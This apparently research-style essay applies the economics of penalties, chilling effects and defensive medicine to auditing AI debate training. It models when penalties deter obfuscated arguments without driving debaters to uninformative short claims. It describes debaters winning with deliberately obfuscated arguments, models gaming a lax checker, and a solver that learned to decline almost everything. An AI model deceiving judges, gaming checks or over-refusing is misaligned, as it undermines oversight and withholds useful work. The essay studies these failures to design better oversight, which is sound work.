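In Kaplow's model the government sets the penalty and the standard of proof separately. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that the two are linked in courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Convictions can become less likely as the penalty rises, as Becker had also noted. Suppose doubling a fine from 100 to 200 makes jurors so cautious that they convict 25% of offenders instead of 60%. The expected fine drops from 60 to 50, so the harsher penalty encourages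 crime. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence instead of being as large as possible for every offence.

Cautious jurors also convict fewer innocent people, so a harsher penalty that makes jurors cautious may not discourage much useful conduct. Its main drawback is lost deterrence. The same could happen in debate if a human auditor knows how much reward a debater loses when flagged and hesitates to flag.

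### Monitoring, audits and investigations

Kaplow compares three ways of finding offenders. Monitoring, such as posting a police officer beside a motorway, costs the same whether one driver speeds or five do. Auditing, such as a tax authority checking a random 10% of returns, costs more as the number of returns grows. Investigation begins after an offence, as when detectives start work after a burglary.

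Monitoring and auditing affect people's choices in the same way, but their costs differ. Under auditing, every act adds to the expected cost of audits, so discouraging even a benign act saves money. If an audit costs 50 and officials audit 10% of acts, each act costs them 5 on average. A benign act worth only 3 to the person doing it then costs society more than it produces, so discouraging it is an improvement. Likewise, fully checking a 400-step argument on a minor question may take more effort than the argument is worth to the judge.

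The cost of audits also weakens the case for combining harsher penalties with stricter proof. This combination discourages fewer people from benign acts, so officials must carry out more audits to check the same fraction of acts.

Investigation gives innocent people some protection that random audits don't. Someone who drives a van at night may come under suspicion, but only if a house nearby has been burgled. Stronger deterrence means fewer burglaries, fewer investigations and fewer mistaken arrests, so it can make driving a van at night safer.

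### Taking too much care

Kaplow considers people who either do something or don't, but many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much care to take. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) studies what people do when they can't be sure how much care a court will require.

One example is a railway whose engines throw sparks that can set fire to nearby fields. Running more trains earns more money and causes more fires. If a court decides that the railway took too much risk, the railway must pay for all the fire damage, but nobody knows in advance how much risk the court will allow.

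Suppose a railway runs the timetable that is best for society as a whole. Expected fire damage is 100, and the railway has a 50% chance of having to pay for it. The last train on that timetable earns 5 and adds 5 to the expected damage. Should the railway cancel that train?

- If cancelling the train lowers the chance of paying from 50% to 46%, the expected bill falls from 50 to 43.7 (46% of 95). The railway saves 6.3 and gives up 5, so it cancels a train that it should have run.
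- If cancelling the train lowers the chance only to 49%, the expected bill falls to 46.6. The railway saves 3.4 and gives up 5, so it keeps the train. It would even gain by adding another one.

Uncertainty therefore has two opposing effects. The railway may escape payment, which encourages it to take too much risk. But taking a little more care also makes it less likely to pay anything, which encourages it to take too little risk. The second effect depends on the jump from paying nothing to paying for all the damage. If the railway had to pay only for the damage beyond what the court's standard allowed, a slight breach would cost almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that the railway would never overcomply.

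They also show that the traditional formula for fines in the economics of crime can give the wrong amount. It divides the harm by the probability of punishment, which gives 100 / 0.5 = 200 for the railway. If every railway found liable pays the same fixed fine, the right amount is the extra harm from one more train divided by the extra probability of punishment. In the first case, that is 5 / 0.04 = 125. With a fine of 200, cancelling the last train would save the railway 8 in expected fines, more than the 5 the train earns. The traditional formula is correct only for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to commit a murder.

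The penalty F in debate is also fixed. A debater incurs the full penalty whether the auditor objects to one minor step or to the whole argument, so it benefits from anything that makes a flag slightly less likely. It might prove steps that the judge would have accepted without proof, or qualify every claim until the argument is hard to follow. Both are overcompliance rather than chilling, because the judge still receives an argument.

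### The chilling effect in free-speech law

The word "chilling" comes from American free speech law. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) credits *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) with the first full account of the idea. Schauer treated chilling as a form of deterrence, in which people avoid lawful speech because they fear punishment. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) lists vague restrictions, excessive costs and disproportionate penalties among the causes. Vague rules make it harder for speakers to know whether a court will punish them, and large penalties increase the harm they suffer from a mistake.

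Speech, for example, benefits people other than the speaker. A newspaper may earn almost nothing from a particular report on police misconduct, so a small risk of a large libel award could stop it from publishing. Its readers would then lose much more than the newspaper would.

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement in which civil rights supporters described the treatment of protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and got some details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

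The Supreme Court overturned the award and ruled that public officials can win damages for a false statement about their official conduct only if they prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Alabama already let defendants escape liability by proving that their statements were true. The Court thought this protected critics too little, because they might withhold even true statements if they doubted that they could prove them or feared the expense of trying.

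The rule changes both what counts as an offence and how much evidence a court needs. An honest mistake about an official's conduct is no longer enough to make a critic liable. Fewer honest critics therefore face punishment, but some officials receive no compensation for false statements that harmed them.

Courts have struggled to decide how much evidence of chilling to require. *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticizes the Supreme Court for never setting a test. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the Court dismissed a complaint that army surveillance was discouraging lawful protest, because the protesters had shown only a "subjective" chill. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their large donors. The Court was concerned that disclosure would discourage people from donating, but three dissenting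 justices objected that it had not required the charities to show any actual burden.

Penney's more basic objection is that the usual theory, which assumes that people weigh the risk of punishment, is narrow and poorly supported by evidence. People who feel watched also start to say what they think others expect, so chilling produces conformity as well as silence. This observation is useful even if language models in training don't share this psychology, because a debater that gives up complex arguments still has to argue something, and how much the judge loses depends on what it argues instead.

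### Evidence from medicine

Doctors can be sued for negligence even when they have treated a patient properly, and researchers have studied whether this risk changes the care they give. Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide or withhold mainly to avoid lawsuits. Ordering an unnecessary scan is an example of overcompliance, and refusing a patient who needs a risky operation is an example of chilling.

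Kaplow cites a 2005 study in which Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals. 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems.

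The survey is better evidence that doctors worry about lawsuits than it is of how much they change the care they give. It relied on doctors' own accounts, at a time when malpractice insurance was a heated political issue in Pennsylvania, and it had no comparison group of doctors who were safe from lawsuits.

Frakes and Gruber studied such a group in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there could, and everyone could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. Closures of military hospitals also moved some patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

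A difference of only 5% is compatible with a survey in which nearly every doctor admitted to defensive medicine, because a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year would answer yes. Other evidence suggests an even smaller effect. *Will Tort Reform Bend the Cost Curve?* (Paik, Black and colleagues, 2012) studied Texas after it limited malpractice damages in 2003 and found no sign that the reform had reduced spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

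These studies test Kaplow's theory only indirectly. Immunity protects careless doctors as well as careful ones, so the military comparison can't separate the fear of mistaken verdicts from the fear of correct ones. Spending on hospital stays is also better evidence of unnecessary tests than of patients doctors turned away. Since patients did no worse with the cheaper care, most of the 5% looks like overcompliance. The best evidence of chilling is still the 42% of doctors who said they had restricted their practice, and some of them may have given up operations they performed badly.

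### When a shorter argument is no loss

Shorter arguments are also doubtful evidence that a debater has been chilled. Suppose a debater usually proves a result in 40 steps, six of which establish a lemma (an intermediate result) that the rest of the proof never uses. After several wrongful flags, it leaves the lemma out. The penalties have made the proof easier to follow, and the judge can still check everything that supports the conclusion, so the debater has not been chilled.

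Suppose the only correct proof that the debater can find takes 400 steps, and the risk of being punished by mistake leads it to claim instead that the result "follows from standard methods". Its answer is still correct, but the debater has withheld the proof that supports it.

Many cases are harder to classify. A lemma may be logically unnecessary but help a weaker judge understand why the proof works, so removing it would hurt that judge but not an expert. A 400-step proof may have a correct 50-step alternative that the debater would find only under pressure to be brief. Classifying these cases requires comparing what the judge could establish from the old argument with what the same judge can establish from the new one, because counting steps before and after the penalties isn't enough.

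## The range of penalties that deters flawed arguments and spares sound ones

Png's comparison gives only a minimum penalty. If the debater can make a short, simple claim instead of a complex argument, a penalty can also be too large. The penalty window is the range of penalties large enough to deter obfuscated arguments but small enough to keep sound complex ones worth making.

The model below is an illustration of where the limits come from. It is not a published result, and its figures are invented.

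### The smallest and largest useful penalties

Suppose a debater earns 1 unit of reward for a win and nothing for a loss, and that on one question a short claim would win 50% of the time, a sound complex argument 60% and an obfuscated argument 90%. Before penalties, the sound argument earns 0.1 more on average than the short claim, which is the benefit of complexity, b. The obfuscated argument earns 0.3 more than the sound one, which is the temptation, g.

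The overseer audits 1% of arguments at random (p = 0.01). Audits flag 60% of flawed arguments (d = 0.6) and 5% of sound ones (w = 0.05). Assume for now that audits never flag short claims, that honest arguments contain no real mistakes, and that the debater ends up doing whatever earns the most reward on average. Compared with a short claim, the options are then worth:

- Short claim: 0
- Sound complex argument: b − pwF
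- Obfuscated argument: b + g − pdF

The sound argument does at least as well as the obfuscated one when

F ≥ g / (p(d − w)) = 0.3 / (0.01 × 0.55) ≈ 55.

This is Png's condition again. The sound argument does at least as well as the short claim when

F ≤ b / (pw) = 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 200.

The window therefore runs from about 55 to 200. Here is what each option is worth with a penalty below, inside and above it:

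| Penalty | Short claim | Sound complex argument | Obfuscated argument | Best for the debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.100 | Obfuscated argument |
| 100 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.200 | Sound complex argument |
| 250 | 0 | −0.025 | −1.100 | Short claim |

A penalty of 250 thoroughly deters obfuscation, but it also leaves the sound argument 0.025 units worse than the short claim, so the debater makes the short claim.

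### How many wrongful flags are too many

A window exists only if the minimum penalty is no larger than the maximum. Setting g / (p(d − w)) ≤ b / (pw) and rearranging gives

w ≤ d × b / (b + g).

In the example, before penalties, a debater earns 0.4 more with the obfuscated argument than with the short claim, and 0.1 more with the sound argument. A penalty can deter the obfuscated argument and spare the sound one only if the expected penalty for the sound argument is at most a quarter of that for the obfuscated one. Since audits flag 60% of flawed arguments, they can flag at most 15% of sound ones.

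| Wrongful-flag rate (w) | Minimum penalty | Maximum penalty | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | None | Any penalty from 50 up |
| 5% | 55 | 200 | 55 to 200 |
| 10% | 60 | 100 | 60 to 100 |
| 15% | 67 | 67 | A single value |
| 20% | 75 | 50 | None |

Wrongful flags affect the maximum penalty much more than the minimum. When the rate of wrongful flags rises from 5% to 10%, the minimum rises by about 5 units and the maximum falls by 100.

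At a rate of 20%, no penalty makes the sound argument the debater's best choice. The debater makes obfuscated arguments if the penalty is below about 67 and short claims if it is above. At a penalty of 60, for example, the obfuscated argument is worth 0.04 and the sound one −0.02. At 70, both have negative value, so the debater makes the short claim. By setting the penalty, the overseer can only choose between these two failures, and may well prefer uninformative claims to persuasive false ones.

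The value of 67 is useful in the other cases too. At this penalty, (b + g) / (pd), an obfuscated argument and a short claim are worth the same. It lies inside the window whenever there is one, and it gives the sound argument its largest possible lead over the better of the other two options. The formula doesn't contain w, so an overseer who doesn't know how often audits condemn sound arguments could still calculate this penalty with good estimates of b, g and d, but wouldn't know whether a window existed.

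### Why rarer audits with larger penalties do not help

The audit probability p appears in both limits but cancels out of the condition for a window to exist. The window runs from about 545 to 2,000 if the overseer audits one argument in a thousand, and from about 0.55 to 2 if the overseer audits every argument. In each case the largest useful penalty is 3.7 times the smallest.

Becker's method of saving money by checking less often and punishing more harshly therefore neither creates nor eliminates a range of penalties that deters flawed arguments and spares sound ones. Likewise, in Kaplow's model of harmful and benign acts, nobody's behaviour changes if the government scrutinizes half as many acts and doubles the sanction.

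This helps an overseer whose audits are accurate enough, because rare audits take less work. But an overseer whose audits flag 20% of sound arguments gains nothing from auditing ten times as many arguments, or a tenth as many, and adjusting the penalty to match.

The audit probability does matter if something else fixes the penalty. Suppose the training software can't subtract more than 20 units. If w is 5%, the overseer must audit at least 2.7% of arguments to deter obfuscation. But auditing more than 10% would, like too large a penalty, make sound complex arguments worth less than short claims.

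Fewer audits can also help if the overseer uses the time saved to make each one more careful. An overseer with 100 hours could audit 100 arguments for an hour each or ten arguments for ten hours each. If the longer audits reduce the wrongful-flag rate from 20% to 5%, there is now a range of penalties that deters flawed arguments and spares sound ones. Doing ten hasty audits with a larger penalty would not create that range, because the audits would be no more accurate.

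### When audits sometimes flag short claims

Audits probably flag some short claims too. If they flag a short claim at rate v, the debater can't avoid the risk entirely by saying less, and the maximum penalty becomes

F ≤ b / (p(w − v)).

If audits flag 2% of short claims and 5% of sound complex arguments, the maximum penalty rises from 200 to about 333. The highest wrongful-flag rate at which some penalty can still deter flawed arguments and spare sound ones also rises, from 15% to 16.5%. If audits flag short claims and sound complex arguments equally often, there is no maximum penalty, because debaters can't reduce their risk of being flagged by switching to short claims.

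Chilling therefore depends on how much more often audits flag sound complex arguments than short claims, and an average over all honest arguments can hide this difference. Suppose 80% of honest arguments are short, and audits flag 1% of the short ones and 21% of the long ones. The average is 5%, which looks like the comfortable case in the table. But no penalty can both deter flawed arguments and spare sound long ones here, because with v at 1% the highest workable rate for long arguments is about 16%.

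### When honest arguments contain real flaws

Honest debaters make mistakes. Suppose 10% of a debater's honest long arguments contain a flaw it didn't notice, and audits find these flaws as often as they find those in obfuscated arguments. Audits then flag 10.5% of its honest long arguments (5% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones), and the range of penalties that works shrinks from 55–200 to about 61–95.

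The additional flags are correct, but they reduce the payoff from attempting a long argument just as wrongful flags do. If more than about 18% of honest long arguments contained an accidental flaw, the range of suitable penalties would disappear. Even if audits never flagged a sound argument, the range would disappear once that share passed 25%, so debaters could still stop making complex arguments.

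Some of this pressure is useful because it encourages debaters to check their work. Whether they check more or say less depends on whether they can tell which of their arguments are likely to be wrong.

Some researchers use the same arithmetic to encourage models to admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses 9 points. At exactly 90% confidence, answering earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as declining. Declining corresponds to making the short claim, and the larger the penalty, the more confident a model must be before answering is worthwhile. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule but warns that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its own chance of being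 right.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this kind of scoring. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that varied between training runs. They checked every answer against a known solution, so any caution the models learned came from penalties for real errors.

On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. But the model also began declining 34% of problems, and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. It lost roughly three correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good. In debate, a similar ratio would mean losing many sound arguments to prevent a few honest mistakes.

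### When questions differ

If b and g each have a single value, every sound complex argument becomes unprofitable at the same penalty. But in practice, a long argument may help a debater greatly on one question and hardly at all on another.

Suppose that b is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 across questions, and that g is independently spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, so both averages stay the same. With w at 5%, a debater that always made the best-paid choice would divide its arguments like this:

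| Penalty | Obfuscated arguments | Sound complex arguments | Short claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| 100 | 7% | 69% | 24% |
| 109 | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| 200 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No penalty now deters every obfuscated argument while preserving every sound complex one. Even the smallest penalty discourages some sound complex arguments, but until the penalty reaches 109, each increase turns enough obfuscated arguments into sound ones to offset that loss. Beyond 109, no obfuscated arguments remain, and a larger penalty only replaces sound arguments with short claims.

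The change at the other end is also gradual. At a wrongful-flag rate of 20%, no penalty in the simpler model both deters flawed arguments and spares sound ones, but in this model some sound arguments remain on questions where b is large and g is small. A penalty of about 50 preserves the most sound arguments. At that penalty, 17% of arguments are sound, 63% are obfuscated and 21% are short claims.

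The change is more gradual when b varies widely across questions. If a long argument helped about equally on most questions, the debater would abandon sound arguments on nearly all of them within a narrow range of penalties. An overseer raising the penalty in steps might then see almost no effect until a single step removed most of the sound arguments.

Arguments with the smallest b disappear first. These may include arguments that a weak judge barely rewards because they are hard to follow, even when the right answer has no shorter defence.

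### The share of flags that are wrongful

Suppose 95% of the arguments in a debate system are sound, and the overseer audits 10,000 of them. With w at 5% and d at 60%, the result is:

| | Audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | 9,500 | 475 |
| Flawed arguments | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 775 |

About 61% of flagged arguments are sound, even though an audit is twelve times as likely to flag a flawed argument as a sound one. Sound arguments are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among flawed ones.

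The share of flags that are wrongful doesn't determine the maximum penalty, although it looks like a strong reason to reduce it. Similarly, the probability of guilt doesn't determine the best threshold of proof in Kaplow's model. The maximum penalty is b / (pw), which doesn't depend on how many arguments are sound. A debater about to make a sound argument has a 5% chance of being flagged if audited, whether other debaters are mostly honest or mostly dishonest. If only half of all arguments were sound, just 8% of flags would be wrongful, but penalties from 55 to 200 would still deter flawed arguments and spare sound ones.

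The share of flags that are wrongful can even move in the wrong direction. If a penalty of 100 deters every obfuscated argument, all the remaining flags are wrongful even though the policy has worked. With w at 20%, the same penalty deters every sound complex argument. Debaters make only short claims, so audits produce no wrongful flags.

The share of flags that are mistaken matters for other reasons. If most are mistaken, people may stop trusting them, and anyone who reviews flags will spend most of their time overturning them. The share can also affect an auditor that is a model in training. In the basic model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor gains reward for catching a misaligned answer, and loses reward for accusing an aligned one and for each audit it does. Suppose it gains 1 for a catch, loses 1 for a false accusation and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing then has a positive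 expected reward only if fewer than 45% of answers are aligned. If 95% are aligned, the reward for a catch must exceed 21 for the expected reward to be positive.

### Models with a minimum penalty and no maximum

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to cases where audits can be wrong. A "solver", which plays the debater's part, either tries to give a good answer or misbehaves. Its attempts also misfire at rate ε, so that an honest answer turns out wrong or a dishonest one turns out right. In the symbols used here, training discourages misbehaviour when

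p(1 − 2ε)(d − w)F > g.

If attempts never misfire, this condition is the same as Png's. With ε at 10% and the other figures from the example, the minimum penalty rises from 55 to 68. The penalty has no upper limit, as in Png's model.

The solver cannot decline to answer without risking an audit. If it could, there would be a maximum workable penalty, because an honest answer would have to earn more reward on average than both a flawed answer and declining.

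Another appendix does allow the solver to decline, and unanswered questions never go to the judge. But its condition for deterring the solver still compares only honest and dishonest answers, and leaves out declining. This omission matters in practice, because one of the paper's training runs, which rewarded declining, ended with a solver that declined almost everything.

In that appendix, an auditor also screens every answer and sends suspicious ones to the judge, along with a random sample of the rest. The probability of review may then differ between flawed and sound answers, so it no longer cancels. If the judge reviewed flawed arguments twice as often as sound ones, the highest workable wrongful-flag rate in the running example would double from 15% to 30%. If the auditor mostly sent long arguments, whether or not they were sound, the screening would help much less. Agarwal and colleagues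 warn that an auditor could even send correct answers more often than incorrect ones, in which case a judge with good overall accuracy might not deter misbehaviour.

If the auditor in the model decides how often to audit, a larger penalty leads it to audit less in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The product pF settles at g / (d − w), the bottom of the penalty window, so doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and leaves the expected punishment unchanged. Training may never settle at this equilibrium, but the result shows that an overseer who raises F can't assume that p will stay the same.

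Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a different kind of guarantee in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study training in which an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, and use audits to push the model away from those answers. Their guarantee requires the push to be strong enough to overcome the reward for fooling the checker, but sets no maximum strength.

In Moya and colleagues' test, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. These audits never made mistakes, so they correspond to the first row of the table of wrongful-flag rates, where any penalty above the minimum works. Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work.

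### Whether the debater has to be rational

The penalty window applies even if a language model doesn't calculate expected rewards, because the window is a claim about which kinds of argument training makes more common.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses a common training method in which a model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The paper shows that this works like natural selection, because behaviour that scores above average spreads regardless of any understanding of why it does.

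Rad and colleagues show mathematically that if answers are either correct or incorrect, the direction of training depends only on the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. An audit accepts sound arguments at rate 1 − w and flawed ones at rate 1 − d, so this difference equals d − w, the same gap that appears in Png's condition. Rad and colleagues also trained a language model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Its accuracy improved when the difference was positive and got worse when it was negative.

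The minimum penalty exists only if the gap is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) suggests that even rather poor checks can have a positive gap, since the weak tests that people use to train coding models accept too many wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. But a positive gap is not enough to protect complex arguments. In the running example, audits that flag 20% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones have a gap of 40 percentage points, yet no penalty both deters flawed arguments and spares sound ones.

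With a short claim as a third option, the same selection process would produce chilling, possibly after a misleading start. Take w at 5% and a penalty of 250, which is above the window. Suppose a model begins with 50% obfuscated arguments, 45% sound complex ones and 5% short claims, and each kind spreads or shrinks according to how its reward compares with the average. In arbitrary units of training time, the shares would change as follows:

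| Training time | Obfuscated arguments | Sound complex arguments | Short claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 88% | 11% |
| 100 | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| 200 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

Sound arguments spread at first because the penalty makes obfuscated arguments earn much less. Once the obfuscated arguments are gone, sound arguments compete only with short claims, which earn slightly more. An overseer who stopped measuring early would miss this second stage and conclude that the penalty had worked extremely well.

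Reducing the penalty later might not undo the damage. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. A debater that has completely stopped making long arguments receives no reward for them, so training cannot reinforce them.

Experiments also show a difference between reasoning about a penalty and learning from it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points and that they could decline to answer. A rational test-taker would decline whenever it had serious doubts. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. When the researchers trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of just 1, it learned to decline about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones.

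Training doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle, which scores zero. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle even if wrong answers had been penalised by 20. If debate training also makes models too cautious, debaters could abandon sound complex arguments at penalties well inside the calculated range. Rare, large penalties also have drawbacks that expected value doesn't capture. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the product of audit probability and fine constant and found that frequent, mild fines improved a model's answers more than rare, severe ones.

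## Why audits flag long sound arguments more often

An auditor reading a 400-step proof has 40 times as many opportunities to reject a correct step as one reading a 10-step proof. The chance of wrongly flagging a sound complex argument therefore rises with its length, rather than staying at the 5% assumed so far. The longest arguments, which debate is supposed to make usable, run the highest risk.

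### How errors add up with length

Suppose an auditor reads every step and flags the argument if any step looks wrong. The auditor wrongly rejects each sound step with probability 0.5%, and these mistakes are independent. A sound argument with n steps passes only if the auditor accepts all n, so

w = 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

This gives 4.9% at 10 steps and 39% at 100. With the other figures from the running example (p at 1%, d at 60%, b at 0.1 and g at 0.3), the limits on the penalty are:

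| Steps | Wrongful-flag rate (w) | Minimum penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 54 | 205 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 59 | 105 |
| 32 | 14.8% | 66 | 67 |
| 33 | 15.2% | 67 | 66 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 146 | 25 |

No penalty suits an argument longer than 32 steps. A penalty of 100 suits a ten-step argument, but it makes any sound argument longer than 21 steps worth less than a short claim. An overseer who mostly audits ten-step arguments will find that audits wrongly flag an average of about 5% of sound arguments, and will see nothing wrong. For any penalty to suit a 400-step argument, the auditor could wrongly reject at most about one sound step in 2,500.

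The table keeps d at 60% for every length, which may be too high for long arguments, since a single bad step is harder to find among 100 steps than among ten. If d is only 30% on long arguments, w can be at most 7.5%, and arguments of more than 15 steps exceed that limit.

A flawed argument also contains sound steps, and the auditor may flag the argument by wrongly rejecting one of them, so the window closes slightly later. If the auditor has a 60% chance of recognising the flaw and the usual 0.5% chance of rejecting each sound step, the window closes after 36 steps instead of 32. With a 30% chance of recognising the flaw, it closes after 18 instead of 15.

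An auditor who checked only ten steps, chosen at random, would keep w at 4.9% however long the argument was. But in a 100-step argument with one flaw, the auditor would usually miss the flawed step, and d would fall to about 11%. In the running example w can be at most a quarter of d, so it would have to be below 3%, and 4.9% is too high.

### Where the simple formula fails

Mistakes about different steps are probably not independent. For example, an auditor who misreads a definition may reject all five steps that use it. If mistakes always came in groups of five, and each step still had a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, the auditor would flag about 10% of sound 100-step arguments instead of 39%, because the same number of mistakes would be concentrated in fewer arguments.

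That helps the average argument but hurts arguments on topics the auditor misunderstands. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. The correlation is between answers, not steps, so it doesn't test the formula. It does suggest that a debater wrongly flagged on one question would often have been flagged whichever sound argument it chose.

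The benefit of complexity, b, may also change with length. If a question needs 100 steps, a short claim may persuade nobody, which makes the long argument more valuable by comparison. Suppose the sound argument won 80% of the time instead of 60%, while the short claim still won 50% and the obfuscated argument 90%. Then b would be 0.3 and g would be 0.1, and the window would stay open up to 119 steps. But a weak judge may fail to follow a long argument, and b would then shrink as w rises. There seems to be no direct measurement of how b changes with length, so the 32-step limit is best read as indicating only the direction of the effect.

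### Evidence that auditors reject correct answers to hard problems

The best evidence that audits wrongly flag some sound arguments more often than others comes from comparing hard problems with easy ones. Gupta and Joshi cite results from a model that checked answers without being shown the correct one. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

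The figures come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who collected 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, all with known answers. Fifteen language models each answered every problem 64 times. A problem counted as hard if the models' average success rate on it was low. To compare difficulty levels, Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 correct answers from each quarter of the problems and looked at how OpenAI's GPT-4o had judged them.

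"Hard" therefore means that few models found the answer, however many steps it takes. Most models can fail a three-line puzzle yet complete a long, routine calculation.

The rejections also had a different cause from the step-by-step errors in the formula. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On harder problems, their own solutions were wrong more often, and they then rejected correct answers that disagreed with them. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. One such mistake leads the verifier to reject the whole answer, regardless of how many steps it has.

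The 49.0% probably overstates the rate for sound arguments. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its final result was right, so a lucky guess supported by bad reasoning counted as correct even though an auditor would be right to reject it. Lucky guesses should make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard multiple-choice questions, because fewer models can work those out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would get more of these problems right. But two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict showed the same pattern. There will also always be problems at the edge of what an auditor can solve, and a judge needs a debate most on those problems.

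Even simple checkers, which compare an answer with a reference by fixed rules, reject correct answers much more often in some subjects than in others. According to Gupta and Joshi, they reject about 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% in general science.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often verifiers rejected wrong answers, which corresponds to d. For most models, this rate showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended much more on which model wrote the answer. On mathematics problems, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a fairly weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

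Debaters trained to win would presumably write the second kind of wrong answer. If d were 17% in the running example, the window would close once w passed about 4%. On a hard question, a strong debater could therefore face both a low chance that audits catch a false argument and a high chance that they flag a sound one.

### When audits cannot tell the arguments apart

On some hard reasoning problems, the verifiers did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues explain this using multiple-choice questions with three options. Suppose the verifier always picks a wrong option and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It then rejects every correct answer (w = 100%) but only half of the wrong ones (d = 50%), since the other half match its choice. A penalty for rejected answers would therefore favor wrong answers over correct ones.

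More generally, an auditor may be unable to tell sound complex arguments from obfuscated ones. It then flags both at the same rate, whether that is 0%, 60%, or 100%, so w equals d. As in Png's comparison, the obfuscated argument keeps its full advantage, g, however large the penalty, so no penalty can make the sound argument the debater's best choice.

When arguments are long, an auditor can end up flagging almost all of them, whether or not they are sound. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of recognising the real flaw in a flawed argument and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step. At 400 steps, that auditor flags 87% of sound arguments and 95% of flawed ones, so a failed audit is only weak evidence that an argument is flawed.

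*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formally describes the extreme version, in which an argument rests on many questions whose answers neither debater knows. The dishonest debater answers them all anyway and gets exactly one wrong. An honest debater might answer the same questions correctly, and a reader could not tell from the text which list contained the error.

Auditing more often with the same auditor doesn't help, because w still equals d. The overseer needs either an auditor who can find the flaw or different rules for the debate.

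### How prover-estimator debate responds

Prover-estimator debate takes the second course. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. One, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw in the prover's argument and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. A round goes like this:

1. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
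2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.

After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. The prover gains reward when the estimator's probabilities are wrong, or inconsistent from one round to the next, in the direction the prover predicted. It loses reward when the error is in the other direction.

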